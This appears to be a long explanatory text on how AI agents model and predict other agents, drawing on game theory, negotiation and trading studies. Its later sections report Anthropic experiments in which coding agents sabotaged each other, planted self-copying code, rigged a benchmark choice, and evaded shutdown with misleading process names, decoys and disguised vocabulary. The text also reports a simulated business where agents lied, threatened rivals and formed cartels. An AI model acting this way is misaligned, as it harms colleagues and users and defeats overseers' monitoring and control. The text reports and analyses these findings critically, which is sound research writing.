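Foster and Young show that, for a positive fraction of the time, some player's predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the true one. Their standard for good prediction allows occasional mistakes, since it requires only that a player's average squared error shrink to zero.

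An outsider may still find the players predictable on average, as in the fictitious-play example. The proof also assumes that players respond to the tiniest difference in payoff, so it doesn't cover agents that randomise whenever two options are nearly equally good, as many programs do. And it concerns prediction from observed actions alone, so it leaves open what agents could achieve if they read each other's instructions or code.

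The result's relevance also depends on the type of game. Two coding agents dividing up the files in a repository both gain from being predictable. The result is more relevant to a security agent that chooses which folder to check while an intruder chooses where to hide a file, much as in the hide-and-seek benchmark.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein addressed Nachbar's problem in 2016 using reflective oracles. If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above some threshold, even when that program consults the same device. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the device may answer at random, which lets two players of matching pennies consult it without contradiction.

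Such a device makes it possible to define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. Beliefs over this class can therefore contain a grain of truth. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result, which allows exceptions of probability zero. The class contains only strategies that finite programs can describe, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range almost never has a value that a finite program can specify.

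The reply shows that broad beliefs and optimal play are compatible in principle, but no real agent has a reflective oracle, and programs can only approximate one. Even with the oracle, a Bayesian agent may explore too little and settle on poor actions, as the buyer with the 90-cent belief did. Leike and colleagues proved that agents converge to approximate equilibrium if they explore by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

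### Steering the other agent's learning

If the other agent learns from what the modeller does, the modeller can choose its actions partly to influence what the other agent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In the Gjerstad-Dickhaut example, the seller with a cost of 50 had a best ask of 62, but this would fall to 60 if an ask of 61 went unsold. Suppose the seller asks 61 of a buyer who values each unit at 70 and wants several. Accepting earns the buyer 9. Refusing gives that up but saves 2 on each later unit, so the buyer comes out ahead only after five more purchases. Since the seller remembers only the last five trades, the buyer would gain 1 at most.

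Other buyers would spoil even this small gain. One of them could take the offer of 61, and if nobody did, they would all benefit from the lower price. Steering a learner therefore works best when a few agents meet repeatedly, which is also when the small-trader assumption fails.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds this idea into a learning algorithm. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that define the two agents' strategies. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ to increase its own return $U_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if the other agent were fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most increases its own return, and tries to increase

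$$U_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} U_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big).$$

It therefore takes into account how its own strategy changes what the other agent will learn next.

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better in any single round, whatever the other player does, and two ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA agents learned to play something like tit-for-tat, which cooperates if the other player cooperated in the previous round. A player facing this strategy learns that cooperating earns more points over many rounds.

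In its basic form, LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs and learning method, which is far more information than a repository or marketplace normally reveals. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each has the wrong model of the other. The same problem occurs when two agents use recursive models that assume the other agent reasons less deeply.

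ShapeLLM, a method from 2025, applies opponent shaping to language model agents without requiring formulas for how the other agent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other competitive games, the trained agents led learning opponents into outcomes that the agents could exploit. In cooperative games, they improved the result for both sides. The games were small, with a few fixed actions, and the opponents were learning through repeated training. A deployed language model usually has fixed weights and adapts only through its context, so a method that works by influencing an opponent's training may not work on it.

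In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that adapt in this second way, without further training. A buyer with a secret budget and a seller with a secret cost negotiated in ordinary language. If they agreed on a price, the buyer earned its budget minus the price, and the seller earned the price minus its cost.

The researchers first tried seven prompts, which told the model to be cunning, desperate, fair and so on. No prompt was best against all the others. They then had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times with the earlier negotiations in their context. For most pairs of prompts, the model did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five, so access to the history was not enough to make it learn.

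One method gives the negotiation history to a separate copy of a language model, which summarises the opponent's habits and then plays the opponent's part. The negotiating agent generates several strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation with each one against this stand-in, and uses the strategy with the best result. When the opponent's likely response is unclear, the stand-in's prompt biases it towards answers that favour the agent, which encourages the agent to try new approaches. Agents using this method improved over repeated negotiations and did better than several alternatives.

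The stand-in can predict that the opponent will reject a low offer in the current negotiation. But it imitates the opponent's average past behaviour, so the agent does not plan for how today's offer will change the opponent's strategy tomorrow. Liu and colleagues argue that the agent can still adapt, because their method is modelled on a version of fictitious play that adds some randomness to its choices. In simple games, that version's expected regret (its shortfall from the best single strategy in hindsight) grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not automatically extend to a language model that only approximates the procedure.

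A player can have zero regret and still earn far less than it could have, because regret takes the opponent's moves as given. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 104. Its regret is zero because no other fixed choice would have earned more against the moves tit-for-tat actually made. But if the player had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

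In a shared codebase, an agent might have to decide whether to fix a colleague's broken test. If the colleague remembers favours, fixing the test today could bring help next week, which an agent that models only the colleague's average behaviour would miss. If the colleague starts every session without notes, it cannot return the favour, and the simpler model works just as well.

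## Whether the other agent is of a kind the model allows for

To predict whether a colleague will return a favour, a coding agent can start with a list of types instead of learning the colleague's strategy from scratch. The list might include helpful colleagues that cooperate 90% of the time and selfish ones that cooperate 20% of the time, and the agent works out which type fits. This can be very fast, but only if the fourth premise holds, which is that the colleague is of a type on the list or close to one.

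### Updating beliefs over types

Under Bayes' rule, each action multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the action's probabilities under those types. Each time the colleague cooperates, the odds that it is helpful rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each refusal divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Starting from even odds, if the colleague cooperates three times in a row, the helpful type becomes about 91 times as likely as the selfish one.

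An agent can identify the other player's type nearly as quickly from a longer list. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, gave an agent ten types to choose from in 78 simple two-player games. The true type was always on the list, and the agent often found it within three to five rounds. Its initial beliefs could still affect its earnings much later, because they influenced its first few actions and the other player adapted to those.

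### When the true type is missing

Now suppose the colleague really cooperates 55% of the time, so neither type is right. In 50 typical rounds it cooperates 27.5 times on average and refuses 22.5 times. The odds in favour of the selfish type are then

$$\frac{8^{22.5}}{4.5^{27.5}} \approx 227.$$

The modeller is more than 99% sure that the colleague is selfish and expects it to cooperate 20% of the time. If the modeller gains 1 from relying on the colleague when it cooperates and loses 1 when it doesn't, the modeller expects relying on it to lose an average of 0.6 a round, so it works alone. Relying on the colleague would actually have gained an average of 0.1 a round.

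More data makes this worse. After 200 typical rounds the odds are over two billion to one, and the prediction is still 20%. The odds only compare the listed types with each other. The selfish type predicted the colleague's actions over the 50 rounds badly, but the helpful type gave them a probability 227 times lower. A type that cooperated 55% of the time would have given them a probability almost three million times higher than the selfish type did. As Albrecht and Stone point out, a model can be assigned all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

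The conclusion is also fragile, because changing a single refusal into a favour multiplies the odds of the helpful type by 36. If the colleague happens to cooperate in 27 of 50 rounds, the modeller favours the selfish type by more than 1,300 to 1. If it cooperates in 30, the modeller favours the helpful type by 34 to 1. Two agents that watched the same colleague in different weeks could therefore confidently reach opposite conclusions.

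A wrong type does no harm if it leads to the right reply. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a player alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the modeller has to match its move once. The modeller considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the modeller succeeds by then. If the modeller's only type alternates starting with right, the modeller never matches the player.

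Albrecht and Stone describe an agent in a simulated pursuit game that did well even when its model lacked its teammates' true types, as long as it included similar enough ones. The fourth premise therefore doesn't require an exact match, but the modeller needs some way to notice when even the nearest type is too different from the other agent.

### Testing whether any type fits

The simplest check is to compare the observations with what each type predicts on its own. A selfish colleague should cooperate about ten times in 50 rounds, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A count of 27 or 28 is about six standard deviations too high. For the helpful type, which should cooperate 45 times, the same count is at least eight standard deviations too low.

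This check can reveal a problem long before the odds look unusual. Suppose the colleague cooperates in six of the first ten rounds. The odds are 2 to 1 for the helpful type, which looks as if the modeller just needs more data. But both types are already doubtful, because a selfish colleague would cooperate in six or more rounds only 0.6% of the time, and a helpful one would cooperate in six or fewer only 1.3% of the time.

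Counting isn't enough when a type's predictions change from round to round, so Albrecht and colleagues developed a test for such cases that runs during the interaction. In each round, the modeller observes the other agent's real action and uses the type to generate imaginary ones. It then scores how well the real and imaginary sequences agree with the type's predictions. The imaginary sequences' scores show how much variation to expect if the type were correct, and the modeller rejects the type if the real sequence's score is too unusual. In their experiments, the test was accurate and needed little computation.

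A modeller that rejects every type could fall back on a cautious strategy or look for new types. The test shows that a type is wrong but not why, so it doesn't indicate what to look for. One remedy is to include a type that learns from the colleague's behaviour from the start. Suppose the modeller adds a third type that predicts cooperation from how often the colleague has cooperated so far, and gives it a starting probability of only 1%. After 28 favours in 50 rounds, this type is more than 20,000 times as probable as the selfish one, and it predicts cooperation with probability 0.56. But it ignores the order of past actions, so if the colleague strictly alternated between helping and refusing, it would miss the pattern and settle on a probability of about one half.

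### The parts of a language-model agent

In a market simulation, the experimenter can list every type because someone programmed them all. The order-book classifiers described earlier had to recognise at most 15 kinds of trader. A language-model agent's type combines its model, scaffold, instructions and principal (the person or organisation it acts for). Ten possibilities for each would make 10,000 types, and the list would still be incomplete because instructions can be any text.

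The task would be much easier if each part changed behaviour the same way regardless of the other parts. A modeller could then learn 40 separate effects and add them up. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) tested part of this idea with a method that places agents on a map without running them.

The method starts from recorded runs of a task, which show what some agent saw and did at each step. For every step, the researchers calculate the probability a language model assigns to the recorded action. The logarithms of these probabilities, minus their average, are the model's coordinates. Subtracting the average removes differences in general confidence, so if one model gives every recorded action half the probability that another does, the two have the same coordinates. Two models are close together if they assign relatively high probability to the same actions in the same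 situations.

Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 open-weight models on the map using 500 recorded runs of household tasks in a text-based simulator. They then ran the models on new tasks to see whether neighbours on the map acted alike. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more closely a model's action sequences resembled those of five chosen models than those of the rest.

| How the five models were chosen | Extra similarity |
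|---|---|
| Nearest on the map | 0.88 |
| Nearest on the map, from other model families | 0.60 |
| Same model family | 0.62 |
| Closest in size | 0.40 |

In three other environments, neighbours on the map were still more alike than average, but by less, and in one of them family predicted similarity just as well. Beyond about the 30th neighbour, closeness on the map made no difference to similarity. Therefore, only a near neighbour could stand in for a model missing from the list.

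Bayes' rule requires the same probabilities. An agent that can run several open-weight models could treat each as a type and check which best predicts a colleague's actions. But it would have to guess the colleague's instructions, and the providers of many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities those models assign to a chosen text.

To test whether the effects of different parts add up, the researchers changed the scaffolds in which 12 models ran. For example, they let the agent look up relevant earlier steps or had it rewrite its plan before acting. Each change moved a model to a new point on the map. On one set of tasks, adding the movements from two separate changes gave almost the same distance and direction as making both changes together. The median cosine similarity was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. On the household tasks it was only 0.63, so learning the effect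 of each part separately would sometimes mislead. The researchers designed all 12 scaffolds themselves, and the experiment did not vary the principal.

### Predicting an unfamiliar agent's decisions

A modeller can also learn from a population of agents and adjust to each newcomer, without assuming that the newcomer matches any of them. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, May 2026) tests this approach with two games. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which can lose value with delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. The agents also exchange messages.

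The training data came from 13 agents that had the same prompt but used different language models. The test used 91 agents from a student competition. These all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts, control logic and fixed rules. The predictor therefore had to cope with a kind of variation that was absent from its training data. (The 91 agents came from 34 teams, and successive versions of a team's agent counted separately, so some were probably much alike.)

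To predict whether an agent will accept an offer, the method first has a small language model read the game so far. The method discards this model's answer but keeps its internal activations, which go into a table with the offers, the round number and a summary of the messages. A second model, designed for tables, then predicts the decision using up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 training agents and any games the new agent has already played.

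Shapira and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The alternative was to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model than the small reader, for a prediction based on the current game and the agent's earlier ones.

| After 16 observed games | Table method | Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash |
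|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.831 | about 0.770 |
| Negotiation | 0.852 | 0.785 |

Part of this advantage comes from data, because Gemini saw none of the 3,000 decisions by other agents. The small reader's activations also helped, since the bargaining score was 0.791 without them. The gap with Gemini was wider for predicting the size of an agent's next offer. In bargaining, Gemini typically predicted this less accurately than always guessing the average would have.

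Observing earlier games helped more in bargaining than in negotiation. In bargaining, the score rose from 0.666 with no observed games to 0.831 with 16. In negotiation, it was already 0.808 with none and rose only to 0.852, so most of what the predictor could learn came from the prices and the rules. An agent that meets a new seller may therefore be able to predict a lot from the situation before it knows anything about the seller's type.

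This study is the best evidence here that opponent modelling can work even when the other agent's type is missing from the model, since none of the 91 agents was in the training data. But it covers only games with fixed rules and clear numerical offers, which are much easier to put in a table than a coding agent's next action. It also measured predictions rather than what an agent could earn by using them.

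### Which part to infer first

An agent that has time to learn only one thing about a stranger should learn the part of the stranger's type that makes the most difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence from a marketplace with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then negotiated for them without further human involvement. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

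Anthropic also ran the market three more times. In two of the four runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all 782 deals, Opus sold the same items for \$2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for \$2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of \$12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for \$65 when Opus sold it and \$38 when Haiku did.

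Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. This had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, how much sellers got or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about \$6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices.

These results suggest that a marketplace agent should identify the model it faces before studying the other agent's negotiating style, and should pay more attention to the principal's price limits than to tough talk. In Fujikawa and colleagues' map of 144 combinations of 12 models and 12 scaffolds, the main direction of variation separated the models, which also suggests identifying the model first.

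One pilot can't support a general rule. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. Hard-bargaining buyers paid an estimated \$0.56 more (p = 0.778), but the result is compatible with anything from paying roughly \$3 less to \$4.50 more, a range that includes the \$2.45 Opus saved. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item were almost the same, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither was significant. Anthropic also notes that another study found that prompting strategies affected agents' performance.

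The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and both models came from the same family. In the bargaining study, by contrast, all the test agents used closely related models, and knowing an individual agent's past games still improved predictions a great deal. The other agent's underlying model is therefore a sensible starting point for predicting its behaviour, provided the predicting agent can identify that model, but agents can misjudge each other's model family. The other agent's own decisions should carry more weight as more of them are observed.

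### Hedging against a wrong type

An agent can also choose a reply that does reasonably well even if its model is wrong. The usual measure of the risk is exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player can guarantee itself some average result $v_i$, called the value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy $\pi_i$ is how far below this value it can fall:

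$$v_i - \min_{\pi_{-i}} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the game is zero, and a player can guarantee it by choosing at random. Suppose a player expects to face the opponent from the earlier example, who throws rock six times in ten. Always throwing paper gains an average of 0.4 a round if this model is right. But an opponent that always throws scissors would win every round, so the exploitability of always throwing paper is 1.

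*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the most damaging reply to the player's own strategy. The player chooses the strategy with the best average result under that assumption. With $p = 0.75$, the player throws paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

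| Strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper in a third of rounds, random in the rest | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response keeps two thirds of the best response's gain at a third of its exploitability. It earns twice as much as the simple mixture at the same exploitability. The mixture sometimes plays scissors, which lose to the expected rock, while the restricted response plays rock instead, which protects it against an opponent that switches to scissors. In this game, any $p$ between about 0.56 and 0.83 gives the same strategy. Below that range, the strategy is to choose at random, and above it, to always play paper.

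Johanson and colleagues showed why hedging matters by computing approximate best responses to seven poker programs. Each response beat its intended target, but most lost heavily to other programs. One target, A60, was so weak that the response to it won 2.17 small bets per hand, yet the responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. A player that stayed close to equilibrium and ignored its opponents' weaknesses beat all seven programs, though by smaller margins.

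A nearly correct model was much less dangerous. Two of the programs were very similar, and the response designed for the first beat the second by 75 on the same scale, compared with 106 for the response designed for the second. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) argues on theoretical grounds that even a full best response loses little when the model is slightly wrong. Hedging is therefore most valuable when the agent may be modelling the wrong type of opponent altogether.

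The player still has to decide how far to trust its model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead limits how much the player may risk. Its method counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It builds a cautious model from these habits and computes a restricted response. Before playing that response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and tries a more cautious response if that amount is over the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the player's winnings but can't push its expected loss past the limit.

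In a small version of poker, a restricted response with $p = 0.5$ kept 46% of the best response's gain at 6% of its exploitability. Li and Huang tested their full method in three small games, and it stayed within its exploitability limit throughout 36,000 test hands. When they used the same model to mix a best response with equilibrium play, the poker strategy's exploitability was almost 14 times the limit. The method's main drawback is that it is slow. In the largest game, short matches often ended before it had enough evidence to exploit anyone.

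These guarantees require a two-player zero-sum game small enough for a computer to check every reply. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to several players and to games that aren't zero-sum, by assuming that each opponent behaves as modelled with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. Nobody can list every action a colleague might take in a codebase, but an agent can limit the damage from a wrong prediction. If it expects a colleague to leave the payment code alone until tomorrow, it can edit that code in a separate branch and check for conflicts every hour. This takes a few minutes if the prediction is right, and the agent loses at most an hour's work if it is wrong.

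## What the other agent wants, and whether best response is the right reply

In a trading simulation, the experimenter decides what every agent wants, usually money. The agents often don't need a model of each other's goals to trade. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut trader, for example, counts accepted and rejected offers without modelling the reasons for them.

The fifth premise of the argument for transfer is that the modeller knows the other agent's goals well enough for best response to be the right reply. Goals matter when the situation changes. For example, a coding agent that has never edited the payment code may be avoiding it or may have had no reason to touch it, and the difference will only show when someone reports a payment bug. Goals also matter when the modeller has to decide whether to compete with, share with or help the other agent.

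### Inferring goals from orders

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from actions to goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a strategy that earns a lot of it. The inverse method starts with an observed strategy $\pi$ and looks for a reward $r$ that would make it optimal. Write $Q_r(s,a)$ for the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then goes back to its usual strategy. The reward fits the agent if

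$$Q_r(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_r(s, a)$$

for every situation and every action.

Many rewards pass this test. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change the result. Yang, Qiao and colleagues note in *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* that even a reward of zero everywhere passes, because an agent that gains nothing from any action has no reason to prefer a different one.

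The problem remains even if the observer assumes that the agent wants money. Suppose a seller turns down an offer of 58. Its cost may be 60. Or its cost may be 50, and it thinks it has a 75% chance of getting 62 tomorrow, so waiting is worth 9 and accepting is worth 8. Watching more days like this one won't help, because the seller would refuse in either case. On the last day of the sale, a seller with a cost of 60 would still refuse 58, but one with a cost of 50 would accept. The seller who waits may also be wrong about tomorrow, so its refusals reflect its beliefs as well as its goals.

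Researchers have used the method to classify traders for regulators. In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) inferred each trader's reward from its orders in a simulated market for futures on a US share index. They used the rewards to distinguish high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy.

The later study by Yang and colleagues used a month of real orders from the same kind of market, with records identifying the account behind each order. They described each situation by the trader's holdings and the balance of buy and sell orders at four depths in the order book. Each of these five figures could be high, neutral or low, which makes 243 situations. Many rewards fit the data, so they assumed that similar situations have similar rewards and that a trader prefers the actions it takes most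 often, then picked the most probable reward.

A classifier used the inferred rewards to tell the ten busiest accounts apart, two at a time, and was right 96.5% of the time. With rewards from the older linear method, it was right only 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The older method had reached 90% in the simulation, but the tasks differed, and two very busy accounts may be harder to tell apart than two different kinds of trader. The older method assumed that a trader has a single best action in each situation and that the observer sees the trader's complete strategy. The second assumption held in the simulation but doesn't hold for a month of real trading.

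The 96.5% result shows that inferred rewards are good for telling accounts apart, but the researchers had no way to check whether those rewards matched what the account holders wanted. A simulation allows that check. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) gave a simulated trader a known reward and tried to recover it from the trader's actions. All three methods tested could learn a simple linear reward, but only two could learn a more realistic non-linear one.

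Rival traders would have a harder time than the regulator, because they don't see each other's holdings or account names. In a shared codebase, reading another agent's request is usually easier than inferring its goal from its edits.

### When both sides expect the worst

In a zero-sum game, a player that knows its own payoffs also knows the other player's, so preparing for the most damaging reply is a sensible precaution. In a mixed-motive interaction, both players can lose at once, and the same precaution can cause that outcome.

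Suppose two agents share a server, and each can leave the other's work alone or block it. The table shows the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second leaves alone | Second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First leaves alone | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First blocks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the other agent leaves one's work alone. Leaving the other alone then earns $3p$ on average, and blocking earns $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Blocking is the best response whenever $p$ is below one half.

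If each agent starts out believing that $p$ is 0.4, it expects to earn 1.4 by blocking and 1.2 by leaving the other alone. Both therefore block and earn 1, and each has now seen evidence that it was right to expect trouble. If the same agents, with the same goals, had started at 0.6, they would have left each other alone and earned 3 each.

The buyer in the earlier example never tested its false belief that each share would raise the price by 90 cents. Here each agent correctly predicts that the other will block, but misses that the other does so because it expects to be blocked itself.

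One of them could break the pattern by leaving the other alone for a round, though it loses 1 if the other blocks again. If the other responds by stopping, both earn 3 a round from then on, which is 2 more than they earn now. With ten rounds left, this is worth trying if it has more than a 5% chance of working. An agent that plays its best response to a fixed prediction never counts this gain.

Better beliefs don't resolve every conflict. If the payoff for blocking an agent that leaves others alone were 5 instead of 2, the game would be the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Even two agents that understood each other perfectly would then need some reason not to block each other, such as future dealings or an administrator who enforces a rule.

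### Three migrations of one backend

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how quickly language-model agents can reach the bad outcome. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. In each group, three copies of the same model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, each from its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python backend (the server-side part of an online service), and Anthropic told each agent to migrate it to a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours.

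An agent in this position finds that its new version has stopped running and something else has taken its place. A saboteur could have done that, but so could a colleague with different instructions who doesn't know anyone else is working on the backend. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose.

The agents then began to protect their own work and attack each other's. They repeatedly shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted harmful code that appeared to come from another agent. Some of that code could copy itself. The agents' assumption that the others were hostile was false at first, but it became fairly accurate after the first attacks.

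Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, most ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were settled within two hours.

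The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that these models often locked the others out before finding a constructive solution. The hours before the truce would also matter to anyone using the backend.

Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They left explanations and apologies in files and notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code, and asked for a human to step in.

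In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest application. In one, the agent with the Rust version looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their migrations.

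That counts as a truce, but it left two of the three sets of instructions unfulfilled, and the agents had chosen the deciding test themselves. The test measured speed, which may not have been why anybody wanted a new language. Asking a human was the better solution, because only the people who gave the instructions could say which ones to set aside.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong replies

An agent that locks out a colleague may have overestimated the chance that the colleague is hostile, or it may be too willing to use force when it is unsure. Suppose locking out an innocent colleague does harm $c$, and failing to stop a saboteur does harm $d$. If the agent thinks the other is hostile with probability $z$, locking it out does less expected harm when

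$$z > \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the agent treats an unstopped saboteur as four times as bad as locking out an innocent colleague, the threshold is 0.2. An agent that puts the probability of sabotage at 0.6 locks the colleague out under the first threshold, and an agent that puts it at 0.3 does so under the second. Better information about the colleague could stop the first agent. The second already thinks the colleague is probably innocent, and needs to give more weight to the harm a lockout would do.

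Anthropic's published excerpts show signs of both problems. Many agents mistook the others for saboteurs. One Mythos Preview agent had a reasonable idea of who the others were, but still considered revoking their access. It recognised that this might harm "real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless struggle that would leave the service unusable. The Rust agent also understood the others well, and used that understanding to pick a contest it could win.

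An agent can also be wrong about its own goal. A best response maximises a given payoff, which the experimenter specifies in a simulation. But a developer who tells an agent to migrate a backend leaves out most of what they care about, including that the agent shouldn't wreck other people's work. Anthropic compares this with asking someone to buy new shoes, which implies a size and a budget. If the agent treats the instruction as its entire payoff, even a perfect best response can be something the developer doesn't want.

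Anthropic suspects that two things separate the models that made peace from those that didn't. The first is whether a model consistently considers what the other agents are thinking and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which behaved worst, repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. The second is whether a model that can act independently also stops to ask a human when it should.

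This is a plausible reading of the episodes, but the experiment didn't test it. The models differ in many ways besides their attention to other agents' goals. A direct test would give each agent the others' instructions at the start. If the agents still fought, mistaken beliefs about goals could not be the main cause. The closest evidence is that the pairs of coding agents described earlier did better when each could read the other's request, but those requests were compatible.

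Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, connects the fighting to overeagerness. As training pushes models harder to finish their tasks, he expects that ever smaller mistakes could set off conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. Teaching agents to guard against hostile ones may make this worse. In a simulated vending business, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson also warns that avoiding conflict can be a mistake, as when sellers agree not to undercut each other at their customers' expense.

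Agents can fight even when their goals don't conflict. Anthropic describes a case in its June 2026 system card, the safety report for Mythos 5 and its general-access version, Fable 5. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems inside the company, and a faulty scaffold sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a request limit. Many of them shut down other agents in their directory and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for instance by giving their processes misleading names or launching decoys.

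Some of these agents did not realise that another agent was stopping them as it shut down duplicate processes. They thought an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them for using certain keywords, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary, which did not help. They failed at an earlier step than the agents in the migration experiment, because an agent has to realise that another agent is there before it can infer that agent's goals.

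The remedy was also simpler, since a separate directory for each agent would have let all of them finish. Anthropic observed this only once and calls such conflicts very rare, but that rate covers all the internal use it monitored, and most of those agents probably had a workspace to themselves. The episode is little evidence of how often agents fight when they share a workspace. It shows that a model that nearly always reached a truce in one setting can behave badly in another.

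### Simulating the other side before making an offer

Best response works much better in negotiation, even though interests partly conflict there too. In the method of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, a language model plays the opponent so that an agent can try out several strategies before making an offer. Their agents haggled over a price and also played a game in which two sides exchange goods. Agent A starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and values each X at 0.5 and each Y at 2.5. Agent B's holdings and values are the reverse.

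| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 X for 25 Y | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 X for 25 Y | 57.5 | 12.5 | 70 |
| 5 X for 25 Y | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If A offers 10 X instead of the even swap, A gains 7.5 more but B is 37.5 worse off, because 15 units of X stay with the agent that values them less. But B can refuse, and if B is certain to accept the even swap, A does better on average by offering 10 X only if B would accept that offer more than 87% of the time. An agent that cares only about its own gain therefore still has to offer enough for the other side to accept.

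Liu and colleagues tested their method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in four roles each: buyer, seller, and first and second player in the exchange game. It did better than the plain model in all 12 cases and better than the other methods in 11, though some of the margins were tiny. In the exchange game, the two agents' combined gain was higher when both used the method than when one or both used the plain model. Better prediction helped both sides, although each agent was only trying to increase its own reward.

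The simulations became more accurate as the agents negotiated more often with the same opponent. The researchers also proved that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the predicted result of a plan differs from the true one by at most the sum of the model's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. For example, if the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.02 on each of five remaining turns, the prediction is off by at most 0.1.

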